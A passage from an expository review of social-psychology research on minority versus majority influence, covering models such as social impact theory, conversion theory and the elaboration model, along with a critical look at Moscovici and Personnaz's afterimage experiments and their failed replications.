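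If numbers matter this much, it is unclear how small groups without power ever change a society's opinions. Latane and Wolf answer that members of a majority can keep one another from noticing that circumstances have changed. A persistent minority makes them notice, which may trigger a rapid change of opinion, as when the child remarks that the Emperor has no clothes. Latane and Wolf add that conversion happens only when the minority's position is "inherently and demonstrably more correct".

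This makes social impact theory more favourable to correct minorities than Moscovici's theory is. But the colour experiments count against it, since the confederates who shifted private judgments gave wrong answers. Latane and Wolf also provide no way to measure how correct a position must be to overcome a difference in numbers.

A faction's position can affect its influence independently of its size. In *Majority and minority influence*, Hutson-Comeaux asked six-person mock juries, initially split four to two, to decide a civil lawsuit. Verdicts and individual attitudes moved towards the faction favouring "not liable". Social impact theory has no term for the content of a position, so a preference for leniency would have to count as part of one faction's strength.

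### One curve or several

Tanford and Penrod (1984) agreed that group size could explain both kinds of influence, but they replaced the power law with an S-shaped curve. Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, gives its form for one person facing N sources as:

I = exp(−4 × exp(−N^1.175))

One of Bond's equations gives the exponent as 1.75, but Bond uses 1.175 to draw the curve and fit the data. With an exponent of 1.175, one source has 23% of the maximum influence, two have 66%, three have 90% and four have 98%. This curve differs from a power law because the second source adds more than the first, as in Asch's results, and sources after the fourth add almost nothing.

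Bond doubted that any single curve could describe the relationship between a majority's size and its influence. He analysed 125 experiments with Asch's line task in which a lone participant faced a unanimous majority. For majorities of two or more, neither the power law nor the S-shaped curve fitted significantly better than a straight line. Earlier reviewers had found a curve partly because they included people who faced nobody or only one other person. Those cases show that group pressure has an effect, but they provide little evidence about how the effect changes as a majority grows.

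The effect of each additional majority member also varied with the setting. Bond compared experiments in which participants sat with the majority to experiments in which they sat in separate booths and received false reports of other people's answers. He counted an answer as private if participants believed the majority would not learn it. The table excludes studies with only one source. Its last column gives the change in the conformity effect, in standard deviations, for each person added to the majority.

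| Setting | Answer | Studies | Change per added person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Public | 79 | +0.057 |
| Face to face | Private | 4 | −0.141 |
| Separate booths | Public | 28 | +0.034 |
| Separate booths | Private | 10 | +0.088 |

Each added person increased conformity most when participants answered privately in booths. Bond had expected informational influence to be strongest there, since the majority could neither see participants nor learn their answers. When the majority was in the room, larger majorities had less private influence than smaller ones, perhaps because so many people making the same mistake looked suspicious, or because participants resented the pressure. Only four studies showed this pattern. The range of sizes was also narrow, since about two thirds of the 125 experiments used majorities of four or fewer.

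These results weaken the claim that one formula covers all social influence, but they don't support Moscovici's account of majorities either. Across studies, majorities had broadly similar effects on public and private answers, whereas Moscovici expected private agreement to be much weaker. But participants gave these private answers while the majority's answers were still in front of them, and the analysis did not cover whether their judgments had changed afterwards. Bond also included no minority sources, so minorities and majorities could still follow the same rules, with one set for public answers and another for private ones.

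Stasser and Davis had proposed such a model in 1981. In their model, Bond explains, private confidence in a view rises with the share of the group that holds it, while public change rises with the square of that share. In the 1976 experiment, the confederates made up four sixths of the group in one arrangement and two sixths in the other. Squaring these shares gives a ratio of four to one, so the model comes close to the difference in open agreement without needing a threshold. But its rule for private confidence still gives the majority a two-to-one advantage, and the colour test found a shift only after the consistent minority. Models based on group size therefore can't match how participants judged colours afterwards.

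### Agreement as evidence

Diane Mackie's experiments were a more direct challenge because they measured private, delayed and indirect change and found that majorities produced more of it than minorities did. They rest on the objective consensus approach, which treats independent agreement among many people as evidence that their view is correct, because personal bias is unlikely to explain such agreement.

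Moscovici and Personnaz also assumed that people expect a majority to be right, but thought this expectation drew attention away from the object. In the objective consensus approach, the same expectation gives people a reason to study the majority's arguments.

Butera and colleagues describe four experiments that Mackie published in 1987. Participants who supported a military balance in the Western hemisphere listened to a recorded discussion between two confederates. One gave four arguments for that policy, and the other gave four equally persuasive arguments against it. Mackie then told participants which of the two positions most students held. She measured their attitudes in private, immediately and again a week later, using one question on the policy and another on a related point. She also asked them to write down what they remembered, and judges coded their reactions to each side.

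Participants who learned that the majority disagreed with them moved towards its position on both questions. The change lasted at least a week and was associated with more thought about the majority's arguments. By Moscovici's own measures, the majority had produced latent influence. However, every participant heard both a majority and a minority, so moving towards one meant moving away from the other. Some of the effect could have come from a reluctance to side with the minority, unless people who didn't know how many held each position showed less change.

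Baker and Petty (1994) explained that a majority might make people think by surprising them. People generally assume that others share their opinions, so they are surprised when most people disagree with them, or when only a few agree. Baker and Petty tested this with strong and weak arguments about university tuition fees. A careful reader should find strong arguments much more persuasive than weak ones, whereas an inattentive one should respond similarly to both. When the message proposed raising fees, which students opposed, argument strength mattered more if a majority supported the proposal. When it proposed cutting fees, argument strength mattered more if only a minority did.

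In this explanation, minority and majority status matter only because they make a position more or less surprising. If so, people should look harder at a blue slide when a majority calls it green than when a minority does. Moscovici's account predicts the opposite, so the explanation conflicts with his interpretation of the 1976 colour test.

### Replies to the consensus findings

Supporters of conversion theory responded with their own experiments. In *Majority versus minority influence*, Martin and Hewstone also varied argument strength to see which messages people examined. In their first experiment, participants examined a minority's message whichever way it argued. Surprise alone can't explain this, because people expect a minority to argue against their views. Martin and Hewstone suspected that Mackie's and Baker and Petty's majorities had attracted attention because they threatened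 participants' own interests, an idea that later theories of context developed.

Another article titled *Majority versus minority influence* tested whether the new attitudes could survive an opposing message. Attitudes adopted from a majority returned to their starting level after the opposing message. Attitudes adopted from a minority resisted it better, but only if the minority's arguments had been strong. This is evidence against Mackie's conclusion that majorities produce more durable change, although lasting a week is a different test from withstanding a counterargument.

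In the article's second experiment, some participants expected to be asked to recall the original message. Their attitudes resisted the opposing message whether the original had come from a majority or a minority. This suggests that careful thought makes attitudes durable whatever the source. It also narrows Moscovici's theory to the claim that minorities prompt such thought more readily than majorities when nothing else does.

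The results on indirect questions also conflict. Mackie found that majorities influenced answers to them more, but *Differential processing and attitude change following majority versus minority arguments* (1996) reports that majority support changed attitudes mainly on the point under discussion, while minority support affected related issues. Both kinds of support prompted thought. A single process of careful thinking can explain why either source changes people's minds, but not why the changes appear on different questions.

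Another reply, from Butera and colleagues, is that defining a minority only by numbers leaves out the conflict that active minorities create, which is the supposed cause of conversion. In Mackie's experiments, the minority was represented only by a statement about how many students held a view, so participants never had to face its members or watch them refuse to compromise. Prislin notes that members of interacting groups argue for their positions in public and actively experience being in the minority or the majority.

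Some evidence supports this objection. In a 1994 meta-analysis of 97 experiments, Wendy Wood and her colleagues compared studies that defined minorities by their numbers with studies that used members of particular, typically deviant, social groups. According to Butera and colleagues, the second set showed a stronger conversion pattern, with more indirect than direct influence. But the two sets of studies may also have differed in their topics and measures.

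The objection is also a problem for conversion theory, whose supporters relied on numerical definitions too. Moscovici and Lage varied only the numbers of confederates and participants. In Moscovici and Personnaz's afterimage experiments, participants met one confederate and were told that either 18.2% or 81.8% of earlier participants had seen the slide as green. If a percentage is too weak to create conflict in Mackie's experiments, it is hard to see why it was enough in these. Moscovici's confederates did keep repeating their answers in person, though, whereas Mackie's participants heard a recording. A fair test would make the majority and minority equally persistent and measure conflict as well as attitude change.

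### Influence from one's own group

Self-categorisation theory, developed by John Turner and colleagues, holds that a source's influence depends on whether people see it as similar to themselves. People expect to agree with those who resemble them in ways relevant to the question. If they disagree, they become uncertain and may change their minds, try to persuade the others, or decide that the others are not like them. Disagreement with an outsider causes no such uncertainty. If two students in a class of twenty want an oral exam, the other eighteen have to wonder why students with the same teachers want something different. If the proposal comes from two students at a rival university, the eighteen can attribute the disagreement to the difference in universities.

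David and Turner (1996), in *Studies in Self-Categorization and Minority Conversion*, argued that conversion theory assumes the opposite, that minorities have true influence only because they are essentially different from the people they influence. They tested the two ideas with real social groups, giving participants a message from a majority or a minority of either their own group or an opposing one. One study compared immediate and delayed attitudes, and the other compared public and private ones.

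Participants moved away from sources in the opposing group, towards a more extreme version of their own group's position, and were just as extreme in private or after a delay. Sources from the participants' own group produced the pattern Moscovici had described, in which majorities had more influence in public or immediately and minorities had more in private or later. David and Turner called this pattern "comparative rather than absolute", meaning that majorities and minorities each had both kinds of influence, but in different proportions.

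The design makes it hard to separate the effect of group membership from the effect of opinion. According to Butera and colleagues, participants already agreed with the kind of message their own group sent and disagreed with the other group's. They may have rejected the other group's message because its position was too far from theirs, regardless of who expressed it.

David and Turner (1999), in *Studies in self categorization and minority conversion*, came closer to isolating the effect of group membership. They gave feminist participants a message from an extreme feminist minority. Some participants thought about differences among feminists, which made the extremists seem like outsiders. Others thought about feminists in contrast to another group, which made the extremists seem like fellow members. The minority had delayed influence mainly when its members seemed like fellow members. Only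 the comparison changed between conditions, so distance of opinion is a less likely explanation for the difference in influence.

David and Turner later called their theory a "single-process" model in the title of a chapter. It explains who can influence whom, but as Butera and colleagues point out, it doesn't explain why people respond to a minority of their own group later and in private, and to a majority at once and in public. People are equally similar to the source in both cases, so something else must explain the pattern that David and Turner found. One candidate is the fear of becoming a deviant, which Moscovici proposed.

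An earlier experiment also raises doubts about whether shared membership is necessary. Martin (1988), in *Minority influence and social categorization*, found that minorities from the participants' own group had more influence in public, but outgroup minorities had as much or more in private. One explanation is that agreeing openly with an outgroup associates a person with it, while agreeing privately does not. Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996), in *Self definition defensive processing and influence*, draw the related conclusion from the 97 experiments that people seemed motivated to distance themselves from minorities and align themselves with majorities.

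Martin's result and David and Turner's may both hold if the effect depends on the topic. David and Turner asked about attitudes central to the groups' identities, where agreeing with the other side could feel disloyal even in private. On a question with less bearing on identity, people may be freer to consider an outsider's argument. But self-categorisation theory still has to explain why they would move towards an outgroup in private when they had no reason to expect to agree with it.

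## The conditional account: context decides which source is thought about

Mackie's participants thought more about a majority's arguments, while Martin and Hewstone's thought more about a minority's. Some psychologists concluded that either source can change minds deeply or superficially, depending on how much people care about the topic, how easily they can ignore the source, and whether they see its members as part of their own group.

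### Two ways to judge a message

Most of these models draw on the heuristic-systematic model, psychologist Shelly Chaiken's theory of persuasion. In this theory, people can judge a message by examining its arguments (systematic processing) or by applying a simple rule (heuristic processing), such as "if most people believe it, it is probably true". A student who hears that most of the class wants an oral exam could apply that rule in a second or spend ten minutes considering whether the reasons are good.

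Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012) explain that systematic processing gives people more confidence in their conclusions but takes time and effort. People therefore tend to rely on heuristics unless they are both motivated and able to think carefully. Either kind of processing can serve a wish to defend an existing view or to make a good impression, so even careful thinking can be biased. A student who studies the case for oral exams solely to find flaws in it is still processing it systematically.

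Systematic processing looks much like Moscovici's validation, but heuristic processing differs from compliance. A student who follows the majority by rule of thumb believes, at least weakly, that the majority is right, while a student who complies goes along without believing it. An experiment showing that people accepted a majority's message without much thought therefore does not by itself show that they merely complied.

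### Why majorities might get more scrutiny

*Majority and minority influence: A dual role interpretation* (De Vries, De Dreu and colleagues, 1996) argues that people usually examine a majority's message more closely than a minority's. In the heuristic-systematic model, people stop thinking about an issue once they reach a sufficient level of confidence in their judgment. Learning that most others disagree can push their confidence below that level, but learning that a few disagree seldom does. People can then dismiss the minority using the rule of thumb that small groups with odd opinions are usually wrong.

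An experiment by Schuurman and colleagues (1995), which Butera and colleagues describe, supports this view. Persuasive arguments changed attitudes more when a majority backed them than when a minority did, but this advantage disappeared among participants who had to do a second task at the same time. If participants had simply been following the majority, distraction should not have removed its advantage, because following takes almost no effort.

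A minority can still get a careful hearing if something makes it hard to ignore. De Dreu and Beersma (2001), in *Minority influence in organizations*, group the factors that can do this under the minority's behaviour, the issue and the minority's identity. Consistency, solid arguments, an important issue and a surprising position all make a message harder to dismiss, although people readily discount a position that self-interest would explain. As an example of identity, they imagine a software design team of five men and three women, in which two members want a new way of winning contracts. If both are women, their colleagues can put the idea down to a "female bias", which is harder to do if one is a man. In this account, consistency, which is central to Moscovici's theory, is one of several reasons for paying attention to a minority.

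De Vries and colleagues also thought that people process majority and minority messages differently. A majority's message should prompt convergent processing, in which people concentrate on the source's position. A minority's message may prompt divergent processing, in which they also consider other perspectives. Convergent processing can change opinions on the point at issue and, through them, related opinions. Divergent processing should change related opinions at most.

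De Dreu and De Vries had already tried to separate these effects in *Numerical support, information processing and attitude change* (1993). In one experiment, students read strong or weak arguments for a university admission exam from a majority or a minority. Some then had to divide 100 points between the source's position and their own, which forced them to weigh the two against each other. Others could give each position up to 100 points, so they could more easily neglect the source. When students scored the positions separately, argument strength affected their attitudes to the exam more if the source was a majority. When they had to divide the points, the minority had more influence than the majority on a related question, whether student grants should depend on academic results.

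This fits the theory, but dividing the points may also have made agreement feel like a concession and so discouraged students from changing their position on the exam itself. The 1996 experiment that found majorities changing focal attitudes and minorities changing related ones had 86 high school students across four combinations of source and personal involvement. That is a small sample for comparing patterns of change.

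### Martin and Hewstone's middle range

In *Majority versus minority influence, message processing and attitude change*, Martin and Hewstone (2008) proposed the source-context-elaboration model. They use "elaboration" to mean thinking about a message in detail, including generating arguments for and against it and comparing it with existing attitudes. The model's main variable is how much elaboration the situation demands.

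When a topic hardly matters to people, they have no reason to examine anyone's arguments and tend to accept the majority's position. When it matters a great deal, they examine the arguments whoever makes them. The source should affect how carefully they think only when the topic's importance is between these extremes. In that middle range, Martin and Hewstone expected a minority to prompt more thought, as Moscovici had predicted. De Vries and colleagues would expect people to think more about the majority's arguments, unless something made the minority hard to ignore.

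In *Systematic and heuristic processing of majority and minority-endorsed messages*, Martin, Hewstone and Martin (2007) tested the model in two experiments. Like Baker and Petty, they compared strong and weak arguments from a majority or a minority to see which messages people examined. The first experiment varied how much the outcome mattered to participants, and the second gave them tasks that encouraged more or less thought about the message. The results followed the same pattern in both experiments.

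| Demand for elaboration | Majority's message | Minority's message |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Accepted without close examination | Not examined closely |
| Intermediate | Not examined closely | Examined |
| High | Examined | Examined |

Personal relevance can change what people want to believe as well as how hard they think. The second experiment found the same pattern with a different manipulation, which makes it more likely that elaboration caused it.

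The argument-strength test has a weakness, however. Horcajo, Petty and Briñol (2010), whose studies Butera and colleagues summarise, found that the result depends on when people learn who supports the message. Argument strength mattered more for a minority when people knew this before reading the message, and more for a majority when they found out afterwards. Their explanation is that learning of majority support after reading makes people trust the thoughts they have already had. A larger difference between strong and weak arguments can therefore mean that people had more confidence in their thoughts rather than that they thought more.

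Relevance alone also can't explain every earlier result. Baker and Petty's participants examined the arguments for higher tuition fees more when a majority supported the increase, even though fees are so relevant to students that they should have examined the arguments whoever supported it. Martin and Hewstone attributed this to the personal harm the increase would cause, since people do not expect a majority to favour something that would harm them. In their test, a majority prompted more thought when it argued for a single European currency, which participants expected to be bad for them, while a minority prompted more thought when it argued for legalising voluntary euthanasia, which posed no such personal harm.

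But the two topics differ in many ways besides cost, and a costly proposal is nearly always relevant. Erb and colleagues (2002) found that prior opinion also matters. People who opposed a position examined a minority's message more, while people with moderate opinions examined a majority's more.

### Whether the new attitudes are stronger

The model also predicts that if people have examined the arguments, their new attitudes will withstand criticism, last longer and affect what they do. In the middle range, this should give minorities an advantage.

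Martin, Hewstone and Martin (2003), in *Resistance to persuasive messages as a function of majority and minority source status*, tested resistance in three experiments by giving participants one message and then another that argued the opposite. In the first experiment, participants read a message they already agreed with and then one they disagreed with. They resisted the second message better if a minority had supported the first. The same was true in the second experiment, which reversed the order, and the amount of thought participants gave the message helped to explain the effect.

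A third experiment included people who read only the counter-message. This comparison let the researchers tell whether the minority's message had protected people or the counter-message was just weak. It showed that participants who had read the minority's message first did resist the counter-message. The later finding that this protection requires strong arguments also fits the model, because people who carefully read a weak case gain little they can use to resist a counter-message.

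According to Butera and colleagues, Martin and his colleagues reported in 2010 that attitudes changed by a minority also last longer. The majorities in Mackie's research produced change that lasted a week, which is consistent with this if her participants had examined the arguments closely. In the model, persistence depends on how much people think, and the source matters only when it affects that.

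Experiments on behaviour show most clearly that context decides which source people think about. In *Majority versus minority influence and prediction of behavioral intentions* (2007), Robin Martin and three colleagues found that people whose attitudes had changed through minority influence were more likely to intend to act on them than people whose attitudes had changed through majority influence. The amount of supportive thought again helped to explain the difference. A second experiment varied the topic's relevance and also measured what people did. The minority kept its advantage when relevance was low, but when it was high, attitudes changed by either source led to stronger intentions and to actual behaviour.

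The second experiment supports the idea that majorities can produce lasting private change when people have a reason to think. But under the model, people should examine neither source when relevance is low, so a minority should have had no advantage in strengthening attitudes. "Low" relevance in this experiment may have been closer to "intermediate" in the others, but researchers would then need a way to measure relevance beforehand to apply the model.

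### When thinking about the minority feels threatening

The models based on persuasion treat a source mainly as a reason for people to think about its message or not. Mugny and Pérez's dissociation theory adds what agreeing with the source would imply about oneself. They developed it because some experiments had found conversion and others had found no minority influence at all.

Mugny and Pérez think that social comparison and validation can occur together, so influence in their theory depends on whether people keep the two apart. Agreeing with a minority that has a bad reputation implies sharing the traits that people dislike in it. If this worries people, they concentrate on showing how different they are from the minority, and the worry distorts their judgment of the arguments. If it doesn't, they can consider the claim separately from the people making it, and latent influence becomes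 possible.

This prediction conflicts with self-categorisation theory. A disreputable minority should be more threatening if it belongs to one's own group, because shared membership makes it easier for people to see the minority's bad traits as their own. People may find the same idea easier to consider when it comes from outsiders. In a 1985 experiment by Pérez and Mugny at an all-girls Spanish school, an outgroup minority that favoured legalising abortion had more influence than an ingroup one.

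De Dreu and Beersma describe a related 1987 experiment in which Spanish schoolgirls heard a minority's case for abortion. The girls' attitudes changed somewhat on abortion and substantially on birth control. The two questions involve some of the same principles, but someone can become more favourable to birth control without joining the people who campaign for abortion.

Butera and colleagues suggest that the amount of threat could reconcile the two theories. Minorities from people's own group should have more influence when agreeing with them does little harm to how people see themselves, as may have been the case for David and Turner's feminist participants, while minorities from outside the group should have more influence when agreement would do more harm. This is plausible, but it explains both sets of results only if the Spanish pupils felt more threatened than the feminists did. A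 direct test would vary the threat while keeping the topic and participants the same.

### The leniency contract

William Crano's leniency contract explains why, on attitudes that matter to them, people might give a minority in their own group a friendly hearing without agreeing with it. The "contract" is an unspoken bargain in which members of the majority listen without attacking the minority but don't commit to changing their minds. Crano and Alvaro wrote in 1998 that people can then consider the message "openmindedly, with little defensiveness or hostility" (quoted in Panteion University's *Majority & Minority Influence*).

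The class debating its final exam can illustrate the steps. Suppose the eighteen students have prepared for written exams for years and care about keeping them. Two classmates make a strong case that speaking tests understanding better than writing. The eighteen don't want others to associate them with the oral exam, but they also don't want to reject two members of their own class. The proposal doesn't threaten the class's existence. So they listen politely, raise few objections even in their own minds, and still prefer the written exam.

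They did not resist the argument much, so they now have reasons that apply to more than the exam. When the department asks whether seminar presentations should count towards the final mark, they are more favourable than before. They can accept the idea in this case without siding with the two students.

The students' opinions then fit together less well, because it is odd to think that speaking reveals understanding in a seminar but not in an exam. *Seeking Conversion Versus Advocating Tolerance in the Pursuit of Social Change* (Prislin and Filson, 2009) cites Crano and Chen's proposal that a large enough change in a related attitude can create pressure for consistency, which may later change the original attitude too. If the students' views on seminars change only a little, they may never reconsider the exam. The contract therefore partly explains how a hidden change becomes an open one,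 which conversion theory left unexplained.

The prediction depends on the details of the example. If the students had no strong opinion about exams, the two classmates might persuade them directly, because a minority stands out and attracts attention. If the proposal came from a disliked rival university, the class would probably reject it. Outsiders whom the class did not dislike could still have a delayed effect if their arguments were strong. A group that felt its survival was at risk would also withdraw its leniency, as de Dreu and Beersma note of organisations confronting a whistleblower.

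The leniency contract and dissociation theory both predict that related attitudes will change before the disputed one, so finding this doesn't favour either theory. But Crano expects sharing a group with the minority to make people less defensive while listening, whereas Mugny and Pérez expect it to make them more defensive when the minority has a bad reputation.

### Prediction or sorting

With so many conditions available, a theorist can explain almost any result afterwards. The theorist can say that people ignored a minority because the topic was unimportant or the minority was threatening, or that they listened because the minority was consistent or belonged to their group. Martin and Hewstone presented their model as a way to integrate conflicting findings, but they then reported experiments designed to test whether each of its parts could predict new results.

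The experiments with three levels of elaboration justify much of that answer. The model predicts that people start to examine a minority's message at a lower level of relevance than a majority's, and the opposite result would have counted against it. The actual result counts against De Vries and colleagues, who expected majorities to get more scrutiny by default. They could reply that something in those experiments made the minority hard to ignore, but unless they specify beforehand what would do that, their theory would fit either outcome.

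Pérez and Mugny's later conflict elaboration theory made a riskier prediction about tasks with an obvious answer. On these tasks, people normally yield to a majority in public and think no more about it. But if experimenters make yielding difficult, for instance by suggesting that the majority is the victim of an optical illusion, the disagreement remains unresolved and the majority should change people's private views instead. Butera and colleagues call this prediction original and cite a 1991 experiment in support.

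Prislin doubts that one model can easily organise all the circumstances in which minorities succeed, though she points to Martin and Hewstone's model as a possible exception for studies of persuasion. To make a useful forecast, researchers would have to measure relevance, threat and group membership before presenting the message, and say in advance which combination should produce which kind of change.

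### Groups that change over time

Prislin also criticizes the field more broadly for replacing Moscovici's question about social change with a question about how individuals process messages. In Moscovici's earlier work, people who have privately converted gradually start to speak up, others follow, and the minority's position eventually becomes the norm. Most later experiments stop after a single appeal. Prislin attributes this partly to social psychology's turn towards cognition and partly to the pressure to publish, since studying individuals takes far fewer resources than following groups.

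Prislin and Filson designed experiments in which a minority could become the majority. In the first, 96 students each played a political candidate discussing fuel-efficiency standards with five voters, who were all confederates, over ten rounds. Some candidates tried to win the voters over to their own position, and others asked them to tolerate different positions. At first, one voter supported the candidate and four opposed. In half of the conditions, two opponents switched sides from the sixth round, which put the candidate in the majority. Candidates who had gained tolerance identified more strongly with the group than those who had converted it.

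In another study that Prislin describes, minority speakers argued more persuasively as opponents came over to them, and less persuasively when the group kept rejecting them. Experiments on elaboration hold argument strength fixed, because researchers write the strong and weak messages beforehand. In a continuing group, early support could improve the minority's later arguments, and an early refusal to listen could weaken them.

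The confederates in these studies changed sides because they were following a script, so the results show how success affects a minority but not how a minority first persuades anyone.

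## Whether minorities change private judgment in people

Most psychologists in this dispute accept that a minority sometimes changes people's private opinions. Moscovici made the stronger claim that a minority can change what people see without their noticing, while a majority changes only what they say. His colour-threshold tests of 1969 and 1976 left open whether the minority had changed people's perception or only their use of the word "green". In 1980 he and Bernard Personnaz tried to settle this by measuring afterimages.

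### Why afterimages seemed a good test

Staring at a coloured patch makes the visual system less sensitive to that colour, so a white surface viewed afterwards briefly appears to have a roughly complementary tint, called an afterimage. Moscovici and Personnaz expected a blue slide to leave a yellow-orange afterimage and a green slide to leave a red-purple one.

This let them find out how a person saw the slide without asking about it. Suppose a confederate keeps calling a blue slide green. If a participant has only picked up the word, her afterimage should still be yellow-orange, but if she has begun to see green, it should shift towards red-purple. She never hears anyone name an afterimage's colour and doesn't know which colours are complementary, so she has no answer to copy.

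The test also depends on where afterimages come from. Moscovici and Personnaz thought that they began in the retina, and considered this a strength because a change in the afterimage would be harder to confuse with a change in wording. But if an afterimage depends only on how the eye responded to the light, a new opinion about the slide shouldn't change it either. Witzel's *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages* (2025) strengthens this objection. People matched the afterimages of dozens of colours, and the results closely followed a model of adaptation in the cones, the eye's colour receptors. A minority could still affect such an afterimage by changing how people look at the slide, for example how steadily they stare, or could change how they describe the colour they see, but neither would mean that they now saw a blue slide as green.

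### The 1980 experiments

Moscovici and Personnaz tested 46 female students at the University of Paris. Each sat in a dark room with one other student, who was a confederate. On every trial they saw the same blue slide for ten seconds and then a white screen for twenty.

The participant first wrote down the colours of the slide and the afterimage on five trials. The experimenter then showed her figures that supposedly came from earlier research. Eighteen participants read that 81.8% of people had seen the slide as green and 18.2% as blue, so that the confederate would seem to be in the majority. Another eighteen saw the percentages reversed, so that the confederate would seem to be in the minority.

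In the second phase, the two students named the slide's colour aloud on 15 trials. The confederate always went first and always said "green". In the third phase, they wrote down both colours privately on another 15 trials. The confederate then left, claiming an urgent appointment, and the participant completed five more trials alone. Ten other participants served as a control group. They saw no percentages and answered privately throughout.

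Few participants agreed with the confederate aloud. The share of "green" answers rose by about 5%, and roughly five people accounted for the increase. The share did not differ between the majority and minority conditions.

Participants rated the afterimage on a nine-point scale from yellow to purple, with higher scores closer to the afterimage of a green slide. The researchers standardised the scores within each phase, so each score is the number of standard deviations a participant was above or below the average of all participants in that phase. The last column of the table is the final score minus the first.

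| Condition | Participants | Before influence | After, confederate present | After, confederate gone | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 18 | −0.203 | +0.269 | +0.338 | +0.541 |
| Majority | 18 | +0.199 | −0.143 | −0.180 | −0.379 |
| Control | 10 | +0.009 | −0.236 | −0.290 | −0.299 |

The rise in the minority condition was statistically significant, and the researchers found no such effect in the other two conditions. Standardised scores average zero in each phase, so one group can rise only if another falls. The falls in the other two therefore don't mean that people's afterimages became yellower. For the same reason, any drift that all the groups shared wouldn't appear in the scores. Relative to the control group, the minority condition moved 0.84 standard deviations towards purple, while the majority condition moved a negligible 0.08 in the other direction.

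However, the minority group was already 0.402 standard deviations below the majority group before anyone had said "green". With 18 people in each group, chance can easily produce a gap of that size. A group that starts low by chance also tends to move back towards the average on a later test, so part of the rise might have occurred anyway. In the last phase, the minority group was 0.518 above the majority group, about 1.7 times the standard error of the difference, which is not significant by itself. The result therefore depends on the change from the first phase, which partly reflects the minority group's low start.

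A second experiment, with 14 participants in each condition and five trials in each phase, is more convincing. The average unstandardised rating rose from 5.10 to 6.59 in the minority condition and fell from 5.06 to 4.71 in the majority condition. Since the two groups started with nearly equal ratings, a low start cannot explain the difference. But ratings varied widely within each group, with standard deviations above two points, and the experiment had no control group.

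The starting scores also raise a question about the slide. The researchers expected a blue slide to leave a yellow-orange afterimage, which would have scored 2, whereas a rating of 5, the middle of the scale, meant "red". The slide looked blue, but its filter let through wavelengths from 430 to 540 nanometres, so the light contained a good deal of green.

None of the participants said in the questionnaire that the confederate had influenced them. Moscovici and Personnaz took this as a sign that the participants' judgments had changed without their awareness, though people whose judgments had not changed would have answered the same way. Moscovici and Personnaz themselves called the phenomenon "more suggestive than it is firmly established".

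### Attempts to repeat the result

Two replication attempts appeared in the same issue of the journal. Doms and Van Avermaet found that afterimages shifted after a majority's answers as well as a minority's. Butera and colleagues explain that this suggested any strange answer makes people look more closely at the slide, however many others supposedly agree with it.

Moscovici and Personnaz replied in a note added to their article before it went to press. They pointed out that the replication had confirmed their result for minorities, and argued that the majority's effect came from the confederate's departure, which can change people's answers whether the confederate represents a majority or a minority. This may be right, but it weakens their original claim, because if people's afterimages shift after a majority's representative leaves, the majority has produced more than public agreement.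 They also argued that even a complete failure of the experiment would not prove that conformity and minority influence are the same. That is fair, since the theory did not depend on this measure alone.

The other attempt covered only minorities. Sorrentino, King and Leo (1980), in *The influence of the minority on perception*, failed to reproduce the result with either the original measuring procedure or an alternative. In additional data, they found the shift only among participants who were suspicious of the experiment, and they reasoned that someone who suspects a trick will look harder at the slide. They noticed this pattern only after the main test had failed, so it needed separate confirmation.

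Robin Martin tested the attention explanation in 1995 by changing the slide. If a strange answer makes people look harder, their afterimages should reflect the slide's actual colours more clearly. The afterimages should then shift towards green's complement with the original slide, which contained a lot of green, and towards blue's complement with a purer blue slide. Moscovici's theory predicts a shift towards green's complement with either slide, because the confederate says "green" both times. Butera and colleagues report that with the purer slide the afterimages shifted towards blue's complement, whether the source was a majority or a minority.

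This result is especially damaging because supporters of the theory can't explain people's closer attention to the slide as what Moscovici meant by validation. In the theory, only a minority prompts validation, which leads people towards the minority's view. In Martin's experiment, a majority also prompted closer attention, and that attention led people away from the confederate's answer.

Martin (1998), in *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm*, then reported five further attempts at replication. Seminar slides from the University of Frankfurt, *Majority and Minority Influence Using the Afterimage Paradigm*, describe how they differed:

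- **Experiment 1** had the same number of trials in each phase. Afterimages changed no more after a minority's answers than after a majority's.
- **Experiment 2** replaced the percentages with real groups, either three confederates with one participant or one confederate with three participants. The result was the same.
- **Experiment 3** restored the original numbers of trials and added a control group, but omitted the phase before the influence. The conditions did not differ.
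- **Experiment 4** copied the original sequence of 5, 15, 15 and 5 trials. It found a significant shift in the majority condition, where Moscovici's theory predicted none.
- **Experiment 5** also asked participants to remember the percentages, in case earlier participants had ignored them. Everyone recalled them correctly, and afterimages shifted in both conditions.

Across all five experiments, participants called the slide green only once.

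Martin noticed that afterimages gradually moved towards green's complement within each phase. This drift can look like influence if the phases differ in length. If a participant's ratings start each phase at 5.0 and rise by 0.1 on every trial, five trials will average 5.2 and fifteen will average 5.7, although nobody has influenced her. In Martin's experiments, afterimages shifted between phases only when more trials followed the influence than came before it. The drift may have occurred because each exposure affected the next. Witzel put a ten-second display and a break between trials to prevent such interference.

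However, drift alone does not explain what Moscovici and Personnaz found, because it should affect the majority and minority conditions equally, and they found a shift only with the minority. Their first experiment also had five trials in both the opening and closing phases, and their second had five in every phase. Martin's other explanation was suspicion. More suspicious participants gave higher ratings, which supports Sorrentino and colleagues. The minority figures may have made more of the Paris students suspicious, which could explain the original difference. With groups this small, the difference may also have been due to chance. The strongest reason to doubt the original result is that neither Doms and Van Avermaet nor Martin could reproduce a difference between minorities and majorities.

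Moscovici's laboratory did obtain the original pattern again. In *Studies on latent influence by the spectrometer method I*, Moscovici and Personnaz (1986) had 48 participants rate the afterimage on the scale and also adjust a spectrometer to match the colours they saw. Only the minority had an effect when participants believed that colour perception was connected with aesthetics, but only the majority produced conversion when they believed it was connected with personality. The researchers had predicted this reversal, because people can dismiss a minority's answers as a sign of its members' personalities. But with an average of twelve people per condition, the experiment is too small to outweigh the failed replications. It also contradicts the general claim that majorities leave private perception unchanged.

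The afterimage experiments therefore provide no reliable evidence that minorities change what people see. The earlier colour-threshold results remain, but they may reflect a change in how people use colour words, which the afterimage test was supposed to rule out. This problem affects experiments on opinions less, because someone can decide that oral exams are fairer without any change in perception. A classmate who defends oral exams also offers reasons to think about, which a confederate who says "green" does not.

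### What 97 experiments show together

Wendy Wood and her colleagues' 1994 meta-analysis of 97 experiments is the broadest evidence on opinions and judgments. Their 1996 article summarises its findings for each type of measure. On indirect questions, people were less aware that their answers could put them on the source's side.

| Measure | Minority compared with no message | Majority compared with minority |
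|---|---|---|
| Direct, public | Small to moderate agreement | Majority more influential |
| Direct, private | Small to moderate agreement | Majority more influential |
| Indirect, private | Significantly greater agreement | No difference |

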